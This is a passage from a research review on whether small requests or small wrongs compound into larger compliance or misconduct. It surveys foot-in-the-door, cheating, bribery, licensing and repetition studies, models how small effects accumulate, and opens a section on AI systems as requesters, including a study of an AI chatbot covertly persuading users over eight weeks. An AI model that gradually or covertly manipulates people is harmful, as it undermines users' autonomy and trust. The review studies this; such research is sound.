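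The setting seems to matter less. Grzyb and colleagues (2025) recruited people online and ran the experiment inside and outside a university, presenting it as either scientific or marketing research. Neither the place nor the stated purpose significantly changed obedience, which was close to Milgram's levels.

In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 people completed all ten steps, and the experimenter hardly ever had to say "Please continue". Most people needed only the original instruction to press each button, so repeated pressure may not explain why they continued. FORRT, citing Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011), reports that more forceful prods tended to work worse. In Milgram's procedure, people always refused after the fourth prod, when the experimenter told them they had no choice. Grzyb and Dolinski note that this prod also contradicted an earlier promise that people could leave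 at any time, so its failure may not be due to its forcefulness.

Nobody has properly separated the effect of the gradual increase from the effect of the experiment's speed. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, for example, the learner made ten mistakes in 34 questions, so a new instruction to give a shock came every two to four questions. Participants had little time to think about what they had done or to talk to anyone else. The argument from small steps usually concerns requests spread over days or weeks. Longer gaps between requests would give people time to reconsider, although they might also make people less likely to notice a pattern.

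Some of Milgram's participants may also have seen through the deception. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry, Brannigan and colleagues analysed unpublished records and found that, in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were painful stopped at lower levels, on average, than people who had doubts. The doubters may have continued because they thought they were doing no harm, in which case their obedience is not evidence of gradual influence. Some obedient people may also have claimed to have had doubts in order to excuse what they had done.

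### How many steps researchers have compared

The table sets out what these designs can show about premise 2.

| Design | Earlier steps compared | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling study | Two or one | Whether a second step adds anything |
| Gradual series or immediate demand for 150 volts | Nine or none | Whether the whole series has an effect |
| Milgram's full series to 450 volts | 29, with no comparison | Nothing about the effect of the number of steps |

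Only the first design tests compounding itself, and it includes no more than two preparatory steps. The second would detect an effect of the whole series but couldn't show how much each step contributed.

These experiments don't show whether a third request adds as much as a second, whether a tenth adds anything, or whether a long series works better over one hour or several weeks. Even an experiment that varied only the number of earlier requests, with groups receiving none, one, three or nine, would need more than 1,500 participants to reliably detect a difference between compliance rates of 40% and 50%.

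## Whether small wrongs lead to larger ones

Most of the requests described so far were for favours that people approved of or at least did not mind, with Milgram's experiments as the main exception. But the argument from small steps is most worrying when the last step is something the person would once have thought wrong. Wrong acts also cause guilt, which could stop people from going further, so they are a good test of premise 3, that the shift lasts and opposing effects do not cancel it.

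Fraudsters often say their wrongdoing grew gradually. In *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) quote Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest known investment frauds, as saying that a person starts by taking a little, gets comfortable, and "before you know it, it snowballs into something big". Such stories are weak evidence, because people who took a little and then stopped are rarely asked about it. Experiments can provide stronger evidence by randomly deciding who faces small temptations before a large one. The experiments below give participants the chance to do something wrong without asking them to, so the results show how one wrong act affects the next rather than how people respond to requests.

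### Cheating for rising rewards

David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and two colleagues report four experiments on cheating in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of them. Over three rounds, 73 students solved maths problems, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers work out who had cheated. The groups differed only in the pay for each correct answer.

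| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Students in the gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of the others. The constant group had as many paid rounds, so repeated chances to cheat can't explain the difference. Feeling underpaid in the early rounds can't explain it either, because the abrupt group was paid nothing in those rounds.

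This is better evidence for gradual influence than Milgram's experiments, because the experiment compares a rising series with two alternatives. But each group had only about 24 students. If half of the gradual group and a quarter of another group cheated, for example, the 25-point gap would have a margin of error of about 26 points. The experiment also had no group with a single small reward before the large one, so it can't show whether the second step added anything to the first.

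Welsh and colleagues attribute the slide to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Overpaying oneself by 25 cents is easy to excuse, and $1 may then seem only slightly worse. In another experiment, they prevented the cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand. If a brief reminder can stop the slide, similar reminders in ordinary life may often interrupt it too.

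### Sixty chances to lie

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) kept the temptation the same and let people decide how much to lie. Participants saw photographs of jars containing between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on the amount in each. The partner saw a worse picture and relied on this advice to estimate the amount. In one condition, both earned more when the estimate was accurate. In others, participants earned more when the partner guessed too high, and they believed the partner didn't know this. The researchers measured dishonesty by comparing each participant's advice about the same jar under the different pay rules.

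The 55 participants exaggerated by an average of about £7 when this benefited them at their partner's expense, and by about £13 when it benefited both. Both exaggerations grew over the 60 rounds. When exaggerating would have cost the participants money, they gave honest advice throughout. A second experiment with 25 people found that lies grew when they benefited only the liar, but not reliably when they benefited only the partner. Tiredness or a drift towards higher guesses should have affected both kinds of lie.

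Chasing larger rewards is also an unlikely explanation, because participants received no feedback and their pay depended on one round chosen at random. They may still have started cautiously and become bolder when nobody challenged them. Lies that helped only the partner are some evidence against this, since they would have carried a similar risk of discovery but did not reliably grow. However, people may worry less about being caught in a generous lie.

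Dishonesty did increase over the rounds, but only modestly. Engelmann and Fehr call the increase "small but gradual". Averaged over participants, dishonesty correlated with the round number at .66 when lying harmed the partner and .83 when it benefited both. These correlations are high because averaging over 55 people removes most of the noise, and they measure how steadily dishonesty rose, not how fast.

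Garrett and colleagues also scanned the brains of 25 participants, looking mainly at the amygdala, a region that is active in many emotional situations. Its response to a self-serving lie of a given size weakened as the experiment went on. The more this response fell from one round to the next, the more the lie tended to grow in the following round. This could mean that lying feels less unpleasant with practice. Engelmann and Fehr think the link to emotion needs more support, such as measurements of bodily arousal while people lie. The amygdala responds to more than guilt, and the scans alone can't show what participants felt.

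Lying does not always increase with practice. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decrease slightly over time. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that the pay rules may explain the difference. Participants earned money for every correct trial, so they may have become used to the reward and had less reason to lie.

### One large bribe or a small one first

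In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found evidence against a gradual slide into corruption. Their first study, described in PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017), had 86 students play the head of a construction company. In each of five rounds, two companies with $50,000 each bid for a contract worth $120,000. The higher bidder won, and equal bids split the contract. If both companies bid everything they had, each received $60,000, so a company could gain a lot from an official who would award it the whole contract.

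Some students could bribe the official with a private holiday, which guaranteed an advantage in all later rounds. Others had to invite the official to a banquet, which gave a smaller advantage, before they could offer the holiday. PsyPost puts the smaller advantage at a quarter of later rounds, while Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* puts it at half of later ties. Both routes cost the same in total.

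Students were much more likely to give the large bribe when they could do so at once. With only about 43 students in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. A gap between 30% and 60%, for example, would have a margin of error of about 20 points. But the same pattern appeared in three more studies, including one that paid students real money according to their winning bids and another with larger payments and no computer players.

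Students in all four studies rated the large bribe as less moral than the small one, so seeing nothing wrong with it does not explain why the abrupt group bribed. Köbis and colleagues propose that a single corrupt act is easier to justify than several, especially when the decisions come in quick succession. Someone who wants to keep thinking of themselves as honest might prefer to take one large advantage and then stop.

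The result doesn't show that a small bribe makes a person less willing to give a large one. The studies compared two routes to corruption. People on the gradual route had to decide to bribe twice, and those who refused to pay for the banquet never reached the holiday. Suppose 40% pay for the banquet and three quarters of them go on to the holiday. Only 30% of the whole group then give the large bribe, even if paying for the banquet made everyone who did so more willing to continue.

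In the cheating experiment, by contrast, students who were honest in the first round still faced larger temptations in the second and third. This difference may explain much of why the two sets of results disagree. The small wrongs also differed, since a student can pass off a wrong mark as a mistake more easily than a company head can pass off a bribe as one. When someone needs agreement at every step, much as in the bribery game's gradual route, asking for the large act immediately may get more people to do it, even if each step makes the next more likely.

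### A claim its co-author no longer supports

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), which writers on gradual misconduct have long cited, reports four laboratory studies in which participants had to catch others cheating. Participants were less likely to criticise someone whose behaviour worsened slowly than someone whose behaviour worsened suddenly. Gino and Bazerman argued that observers could overlook gradual misconduct without meaning to, because they were not fully aware of their own lapse.

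The argument from small steps could apply to observers even if people never slid into wrongdoing themselves. A person watching a long series of slightly worsening acts might accept the last one because it differed so little from the one before.

Max Bazerman no longer stands by *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. In a statement dated 25 February 2025 on the paper's Many Co-Authors page, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it "did not confirm the results". Many Co-Authors collects reports from Francesca Gino's collaborators on who gathered and held the data for their joint papers. Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he had never had the raw data or the data needed to reproduce the results.

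According to The Atlantic, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Gino denies this. The 2009 paper is not among the four.

Bazerman's statement gives no figures for the replication, so it is hard to say how strongly the result counts against the original effect. This replication is easy to confuse with *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025). Bazerman co-wrote that one too, but it tested a different paper, about how seemingly irrelevant details affect people's judgments of unethical behaviour. The failed replication means the 2009 paper is no longer good evidence that people notice gradual misconduct less readily than sudden misconduct, though it does not prove that they notice both equally readily. The cheating and lying experiments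 are unaffected, because they measured participants' own behaviour.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is usually described as working against consistency. In the best-known experiments, by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), people who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely than others to favour a white or male candidate in an imaginary hiring decision. Having shown that they were not prejudiced, they may have felt freer to make a choice that could look prejudiced.

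There are two main explanations. The first is that a good deed earns people moral credit, so they can then do something bad and still feel moral enough. The second is that a good deed makes people interpret a later, doubtful act more favorably. Moral credit should offset many kinds of wrongdoing, while a more favorable interpretation should only help with related kinds, since showing that one isn't sexist does not make stealing look innocent.

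Replications of licensing experiments have had mixed results. Ferguson and colleagues report that a large replication of Monin and Miller's experiment, with 3,286 participants, found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original. If 30% of a control group made the discriminatory choice, an effect of 0.87 would raise this to about 67%, and an effect of 0.15 to about 36%. Researchers also failed to reproduce three other prominent results. In one of these attempts, people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity, the opposite of what licensing predicts.

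Two earlier meta-analyses found average licensing effects of just over 0.3, but they included only studies in which the researchers had predicted licensing, which left out the foot-in-the-door experiments. Ferguson and colleagues instead chose studies by their design. They sorted the results by whether the first act and the behaviour measured afterwards were good or bad. The table leaves out foot-in-the-door studies, where one good act clearly led to another. A positive *g* means that the later behaviour balanced the first act, and a negative *g* means that it was consistent with it.

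| First act | Later behaviour measured | Number of effects | Average *g* | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 67 | 0.25 | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| Good | Good | 109 | 0.03 | – |
| Bad | Good | 113 | 0.27 | −0.01 or 0.12 |
| Bad | Bad | 18 | −0.02 | – |

Taken at face value, a *g* of 0.25 means that if 30% of a control group cheated, about 40% would cheat after a good deed. Two methods of correcting for missing studies reduce the effect to about zero. Ferguson and colleagues warn that both methods can overcorrect when studies are small and their results vary widely, so they advise against taking the corrected figure as the true one. The large replication also suggests that licensing may be real but small.

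The pattern does not fit either explanation well. The bank-account theory predicts no licensing when people do wrong in the same area as an earlier good deed, because they risk looking like hypocrites, but licensing did appear there in the main analysis. Another proposal is that people use their good deeds as an excuse to themselves when tempted. This would explain why licensing appeared when people could gain by cheating, but not when they only had a chance to do good.

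How licensing bears on premise 3 depends on which kind of act comes next. If licensing made people less willing to do another good deed, it would weaken a series of requests for favours, but the average of 0.03 gives little sign of this. If it makes people more willing to do wrong after a good deed, it could help someone who starts with worthy requests and later asks for something dubious. None of the foot-in-the-door studies in the meta-analysis tested such a sequence, because all of them ended with a request for help.

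### After a first wrong act

People who have done something wrong often try to make up for it, which psychologists call moral compensation. In an experiment by Carlsmith and Gross (1969), people who thought they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign. The average effect of moral compensation, 0.27, is about as large as that of licensing and shrinks in the same way after correction. Moral compensation also overlaps with door-in-the-face, because Ferguson and colleagues count refusing to help a good cause as a bad act, so some of the people counted as compensating had only turned down a large request and then granted a smaller one.

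People who make amends for a wrong can still do wrong again, so compensation does not necessarily protect them from sliding into worse behaviour. Someone who cheats on an expense claim may give more to charity that week and cheat on the next claim as well. To find out whether a first wrong makes another more likely, researchers have to measure further wrongdoing, and only 18 of the effects are based on such measures.

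Those 18 effects average almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.24. If 30% of a control group did something wrong, this interval would be consistent with a rate of about 22% to 42% among people who had already done wrong. Ferguson and colleagues therefore found no reliable evidence that bad acts lead to more bad acts, but they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one they found for licensing.

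The average may also combine effects in opposite directions. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects (*tau*) is 0.44. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, wrongdoing would increase by more than 0.2 standard deviations in about a third of settings and decrease by more than that in nearly another third. This estimate of *tau* is very rough because it comes from 18 effects, but individual experiments have found both increases and decreases. Cornelissen and colleagues (2013) asked people to remember something unethical they had done. Those who thought about it in terms of abstract values were then more likely to cheat than a control group, while those who thought about its concrete consequences were less likely to.

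### How both findings can be true

The null result is compatible with the cheating experiment because they test different things. Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments that randomly assigned people to a first wrong act or a control condition and then measured a second act in the same session. If researchers measured several later acts in a fixed order, the meta-analysis counted only the first. Most of the pooled studies therefore have two steps, and Ferguson and colleagues note that outside the foot-in-the-door literature the second is not necessarily larger than the first. Welsh and colleagues assigned people to rising rewards and let them choose whether to cheat, so such an experiment would probably not have qualified for the meta-analysis.

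The two-step design would also miss a gradual escalation. If each small wrong raised the chance of the next by only 0.05 standard deviations, the average of 18 effects would be far too imprecise to detect it, even though ten such shifts would total 0.5 if they added up fully. A two-step experiment can't test whether they do add up, which is the question in premise 2.

Participants also see the first act differently. Many studies of moral compensation ask people to recall an immoral act, which makes them think of it as immoral, so they may feel guilty and want to behave better. The slippery-slope theory concerns acts small enough to excuse, like overpaying oneself by 25 cents. If that theory is right, clearly labelling the first act as wrong would prevent the slide, because people could no longer excuse the act. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same rising rewards and pointing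 out to half of them, after the first round, that some people had cheated.

None of this evidence covers long periods. The cheating and lying took place over a few rounds or blocks in the laboratory, and the bribery decisions came in quick succession. Longer gaps might make a gradual route more effective than it was in the bribery game, since people may be less reluctant to repeat a corrupt act after a few weeks than after a few minutes. Longer gaps might also weaken compensation. If people compensate because they feel guilty, and the guilt fades as quickly as it seems to after they refuse a request, someone who waits a week before asking them to take the next step would meet less resistance.

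## Ways that many small effects can combine

The combined effect of five or ten small requests depends on how much one request raises compliance, how much of each shift remains when the next request comes, whether people grow resistant, and how many drop out. The calculations below illustrate this with invented assumptions. Only the starting figure, a foot-in-the-door effect of *r* = .17, comes from a meta-analysis of experiments, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*.

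### Adding, fading and resistance

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 corresponds to a difference of *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), or about 0.345 standard deviations. The odds ratio is then e raised to the power π*d*/√3, which is about 1.87. (Reading *r* directly as 58.5% against 41.5% gives about 2.0, which would make the figures below slightly higher.)

Suppose 20% of a control group would grant the target request, so their odds of agreeing are 0.25. One earlier request multiplies the odds by 1.87, to about 0.47, which means 32% agree.

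The effects of several requests are easier to combine in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by 1.87 is the same as adding 0.63 to the log-odds. Adding log-odds can never produce a rate above 100%, whereas adding 12 percentage points per request would push the rate past 100% at the seventh request.

Let *b* be the shift from one request, here 0.63, and let *k* be the share of the accumulated shift that remains when the next request comes. After *n* earlier requests:

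log-odds of agreeing = log-odds in the control group + *b*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹)

If every shift lasts, *k* is 1 and the total shift is *n* times *b*. Five earlier requests then raise compliance from 20% to about 85%. If half of the accumulated shift fades between requests, *k* is 0.5 and five requests raise compliance to only about 46%. Further requests add little, because the total shift can't exceed twice the first, which would bring compliance to about 47%. If only the latest request counts, *k* is 0 and compliance stays at 32% however many requests come before.

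Growing resistance to repeated requests can make the total effect fall. Suppose every shift lasts, but the second request also lowers the log-odds by 0.2, the third by a further 0.4, the fourth by a further 0.6 and so on. Compliance peaks at 48% after four requests and drops below the control group's 20% after eight.

| Earlier requests | Every shift lasts | Half fades between requests | Only the latest counts | Every shift lasts, but resistance grows |
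|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 62% | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| 5 | 85% | 46% | 32% | 44% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% | 32% | 2% |

All four columns start with 20% and 32%, so an experiment with one earlier request can't distinguish between them. Even five earlier requests would barely separate fading from growing resistance.

### How quickly shifts fade

Some studies of persuasion by AI chatbots have measured how much the effect fades. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect on political opinions remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers asked people again five to ten months later.

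If shifts always lost 60% of their size each month, only 1% would remain after five months. About 14% remained in the second study, so fading may slow and leave a small lasting change. However, the two studies used different conversations and participants.

How much fading matters depends on how often the requests come. Suppose a shift in willingness also fades by 60% in a month, at a steady rate. With monthly requests, compliance in the example could never rise above about 42%. With weekly requests, about 81% of the accumulated shift would remain at each new request, and compliance could approach 87%. So a seemingly short-lived effect can build up if the requests are frequent enough and don't provoke more resistance.

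### Losing people along the way

In a long sequence, some people may never receive the target request, because each step may depend on the one before or because they may stop responding. If 90% of the remaining people agree at each step, about 35% get through ten steps (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The sequence will then do worse than asking outright if more than 35% of people would grant the target request when asked directly.

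A sequence of requests can also do worse than asking outright when the requests are harder. In the example where half of the shift fades, about 47% of those who complete ten steps grant the target request, but they are only 16% of the people who started. Asking outright would have persuaded 20%. Under these assumptions, the requester would do best with two steps, which get about 32% of the original group to agree. If every shift lasts, five steps work best, and about 50% agree.

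These figures are rough because they apply the average shift to everyone who continues. People who keep saying yes are probably more willing than average to begin with, so somewhat more of them would grant the target request.

### Why the people who remain seem easier to influence

Suppose that earlier requests have no influence on how people respond to later ones. Half of people have a 90% chance of granting any request, and the other half have a 30% chance. On the first request, 60% agree. Three quarters of those who agree belong to the more willing half, so 75% of all who agreed grant the second request. Among people who have granted three requests, 96% belong to the more willing half, and about 88% grant the fourth.

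A company that looked only at its remaining users would see agreement rise from 60% to 88%, even though no user had changed. Rising agreement among remaining users therefore does not show that small effects compound.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe the same problem in studies of death rates, divorce and reoffending. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen even if no individual prisoner reforms, because some may have had a high risk all along and returned to prison early, leaving mostly people with a low risk. They also show that the observed rate can fall for a while even if everyone's risk is rising.

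The same can happen with requests. Even if everyone in the example becomes two percentage points less willing with each request, agreement among those who remain rises from 60% on the first request to 82% on the fourth. The company might conclude that its requests were making people more willing to agree when they were making them less willing.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, by the economist James Heckman (1981), distinguishes *true state dependence*, in which an event changes a person's chances of experiencing it again, from *spurious state dependence*, in which past events only reveal differences between people that were already there. Heckman illustrates this by imagining that each person draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means the event happens. For requests, a red ball would mean saying yes.

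In one version of Heckman's urn model, each person has an urn with a different mix of red and black balls and always puts back the ball they drew. Someone who has drawn red before is more likely to draw it again, but only because their urn contained more red balls from the start. In another version, drawing red adds more red balls to the urn, which corresponds to compounding. Heckman also describes two variants, which can be applied to requests by treating red as agreeing and black as refusing. In the first, drawing black removes the red balls added during the latest run, so a single refusal would wipe out the earlier shifts. In the second, only the first red ball in a run adds more, so a second yes in a row would add nothing.

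In another version, some of each person's balls are replaced at random after every draw, regardless of what that person drew. Recent draws then predict the next one better than older draws do, although no draw affects later ones. This pattern could easily be mistaken for influence that fades. People's moods or free time might change in the same random way, so they could say yes several times in a good week without one yes causing another.

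Heckman applied a statistical model to married women's employment and found both kinds of dependence. Having worked before made later work more likely for women past their childbearing years, but methods that didn't properly account for differences between women greatly exaggerated this effect. A study of user records could likewise detect a real influence but overestimate it.

Random assignment solves this problem only if researchers keep the groups intact. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. In nearly half, researchers selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment could have affected, such as whether participants passed a later check. This can bias the results by any amount, in either direction. Researchers would make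 this mistake if they compared only the people who completed ten requests with a full control group.

### What happens with repeated messages

Researchers have measured how the effect of a message changes as it is repeated, but foot-in-the-door research lacks comparable data for repeated requests. The message studies usually measure beliefs or attitudes, so they are only indirect evidence about compliance.

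In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements, such as one about how long giraffes are pregnant, and varied how many times each statement appeared in a single session. A week later, participants rated how true these statements and some new ones seemed, from 1 to 6. The two experiments had 51 and 57 participants in the final analysis.

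| Times shown | Average rating, experiment 1 | Average rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Seeing a statement once produced about half of the total gain from seeing it 27 times. Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. But the ratings seem to level off even faster. On their curve, going from one showing to nine should add more than twice as much as the first showing. In the second experiment, it added slightly less than the first showing did. The results look more like the example where half of the shift fades and the total never exceeds twice the first effect.

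People may react differently if they notice someone trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated up to seven times the claim that microcredit reduced poverty. Repetition directly increased readers' belief in the claim, but it also made them trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief.

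John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979) found that agreement with a message rose and then fell as people heard it up to five times. Claypool et al. attribute the rise to having more chances to think about the arguments. In Schmidt and Eisend's meta-analysis, *Advertising Repetition* (2015), attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Hassan and Barber cite another meta-analysis in which liking for initially neutral things kept rising until about 62 exposures. These peaks are so far apart that they offer little basis for guessing where a series of requests would start to backfire.

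Repetition doesn't always change attitudes. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. The advertisements produced more reactance than control messages but didn't change attitudes. Anger rose steadily with further exposures.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. A summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for action among people who viewed scientific authority favourably and reduced it among those who did not. If the two groups were the same size and their support changed by equal amounts, the average would stay the same.

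### Influence over months and years

The strongest evidence that repeated influence can build up comes from research on energy saving. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied programmes covering 234,000 American households. Some households received regular reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave energy-saving tips. After about two years, the reports stopped for a randomly chosen subset of these households.

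Households cut their electricity use soon after each early report, but their use then rose again. For those on quarterly reports, the immediate reduction would have disappeared in just over three months without another report. After two years, however, the savings were much more durable, shrinking by only 10% to 20% a year once the reports stopped. Households that kept receiving reports saved 50% to 60% more than those whose reports had stopped.

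Repetition therefore both renewed the fading effect and made it fade more slowly. Allcott and Rogers suggest that households gradually formed habits or bought more efficient equipment. The formula above assumes a constant *k*, so it would underestimate this build-up if researchers estimated *k* from the first few reports.

The total effect was still only about 3% of electricity use in the second year. The purpose of the reports was also clear, and saving energy reduced people's bills. People might resist more if the requests became larger or served only the person making them.

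Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated influence that was meant to go unnoticed. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect was not significant in any survey during the eight weeks and showed no clear sign of growing.

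This is evidence against rapid compounding, but many participants received few of the intended steps. Four in ten people in the persuasion group never encountered the topic, basic income. On average, those assigned to arguments for it had three conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned to arguments against it had about two. Velez and colleagues also compared people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for persuasion with people whose conversations suggested few. The first group had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but the effect was no larger.

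Some results suggest that the effect fades. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. However, which group people fell into depended on what they chose to talk about during the experiment, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the difference as causal.

Data from repeated conversations may not show whether small effects compound. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed people who discussed the same topic with an AI model over four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of four models. This allows a fair comparison of the models, but measuring compounding would also require varying the number of conversations.

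### An experiment that could tell the cases apart

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to receive zero, one, three or ten requests before the same target request. The ten-request group is important because several of the possibilities look alike after three or five requests. To distinguish between the 32% and 43% predicted after three requests, the experiment would need about 300 people in each of the one-request and three-request groups.

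Ideally, researchers would count everyone they assigned and make the target request even to those who had stopped responding, perhaps through a different person. They could then separate changes in willingness from the effects of dropout. A new requester might also reduce reactance, so they would need to randomly vary who made the target request in every group.

Groups that receive fewer requests should get neutral messages instead, so that every group has the same amount of contact with the requester. The last request before the target request should also be the same size in every group and come the same amount of time before the target. Otherwise, a series that ends with a large request might outperform a single small request only because of its last step.

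Researchers could measure whether an effect persists by making the target request to some people after a day and to others after a month. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested how repetition affected belief in statements immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found an effect at all four times. A compliance experiment should use different people at each delay, because asking the same person twice would add another step to the sequence.

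Another approach is to randomise every request separately. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long trial of an app that encourages people to walk more and repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a suggestion. A similar trial with requests could measure whether a request works better or worse after several recent ones, using many observations from each person. It would be less useful for comparing ten requests with none, because if each request had a 50% chance of being sent, only about one person in a thousand would receive all ten, and equally few would receive none.

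## Evidence on machines that make requests of people

Premise 4 is that AI systems produce such shifts in people. Researchers have tested sequential requests made through computers since about 2001, but in most early experiments people thought another person was asking. In later experiments, a robot or chatbot made both requests itself, usually within a single conversation. Studies that follow people for weeks or months are more recent and mostly measure opinions, judgements or well-being rather than compliance.

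### Requests by e-mail, web page and avatar

In an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen (2002), university students received an e-mail from a fictitious fellow student who wanted help saving a document in a different format. The same person then asked them to answer 40 questions about their eating habits. Guadagno (2013), in *Social Influence Online*, reports that 76% of those who had helped with the document agreed to the survey, compared with 44% of the control group.

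Markey, Wells and Markey tried the technique in a chat room. Someone posing as a new internet user asked for help with the chat room's features, then asked the same person to send an e-mail to check that the address worked. Of those who had helped, 16% sent the e-mail, compared with 2% of the control group.

Guéguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a website that supported a humanitarian organisation. Some visitors had to consider a petition before they reached the donation request. According to Guadagno, those who signed it read more pages and followed more links than the control group. But reading about a charity is a smaller commitment than giving to it, and people who sign a petition are probably already more interested in the cause.

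The e-mail and website studies warrant the same caution as Guéguen's other work. A journal retracted five of his papers in February 2025, and Retraction Watch also lists retractions of his studies about men carrying guitar cases, in 2020, and women wearing red, in 2022. Neither the e-mail study nor the website study is among these retracted papers.

Eastwick and Gardner (2009) tested the foot-in-the-door technique in There.com, a virtual world where people control animated figures called avatars. A researcher used an avatar to approach other users and ask to take a screenshot of them for a photo scavenger hunt. The researcher then asked them to teleport to a distant part of the virtual world for another picture. Users agreed to teleport more often when the screenshot request came first than when the researcher only asked them to teleport. This was true whether the researcher's avatar had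 black or white skin.

*To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World* (2020) used almost the same script in another virtual world, Second Life, but varied the requester's avatar more widely, from a man or a woman to a flower, a balloon or a cube. With a human-like avatar, the small request raised agreement from 32.5% (26 of 80) to 71% (57 of 80). With an object, it made almost no difference.

These figures leave out 87 of the 287 people who received the small request, because they refused it. The e-mail and chat room figures also cover only people who had granted the first request. Leaving out refusals inflates the foot-in-the-door effect, but the published rates allow a rough check. If people who refuse the small request would also refuse the large one, the technique beats asking outright only when the share of people who grant the small request exceeds the minimum in the last column of the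 table.

| Setting | Agreed after granting small request | Agreed in control group | Share who must grant the small request |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 76% | 44% | 58% |
| Chat room | 16% | 2% | 13% |
| Second Life, human-like avatar | 71% | 32.5% | 46% |
| Second Life, object avatar | 39% | 36% | 91% |

In the Second Life experiment, 70% of people granted the small request. When those who refused it are also counted, the reported overall effect disappears. Of the 287 people who received the small request, 104 (36%) accepted the trip, compared with 34.5% of the control group. If the share who granted the small request was similar for every avatar, human-like avatars still did better than asking outright, by about 17 percentage points instead of 39, while objects did about 9 points worse. The experiment therefore supports foot-in-the-door for human-like avatars, but not for all avatars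 combined.

Petrova, Cialdini and Sills asked students online to complete a short questionnaire and, a month later, a longer one. American-born students accepted the first request less often than Asian international students did, but those who accepted it were more likely than their Asian counterparts to accept the second. Guadagno interprets this as a sign that the technique works better on people from individualistic cultures. It could also be a selection effect, since the smaller share of Americans who accepted the first request were probably keener than average and might have completed the longer questionnaire anyway.

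All of these experiments tested requests made through a computer. The person asking was invented or hidden behind an avatar, but participants had reason to think a real person was asking. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to requests they know come from a machine.

### Robots and chatbots that ask for themselves

Austin Lee and Jake Liang had a robot use foot-in-the-door on people. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) describe the effect as strong in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*. The effect did not depend on how credible the robot seemed or how well it performed. This is what one would expect if self-perception explains the effect, since people can learn that they are helpful from helping a robot as well as from helping a person.

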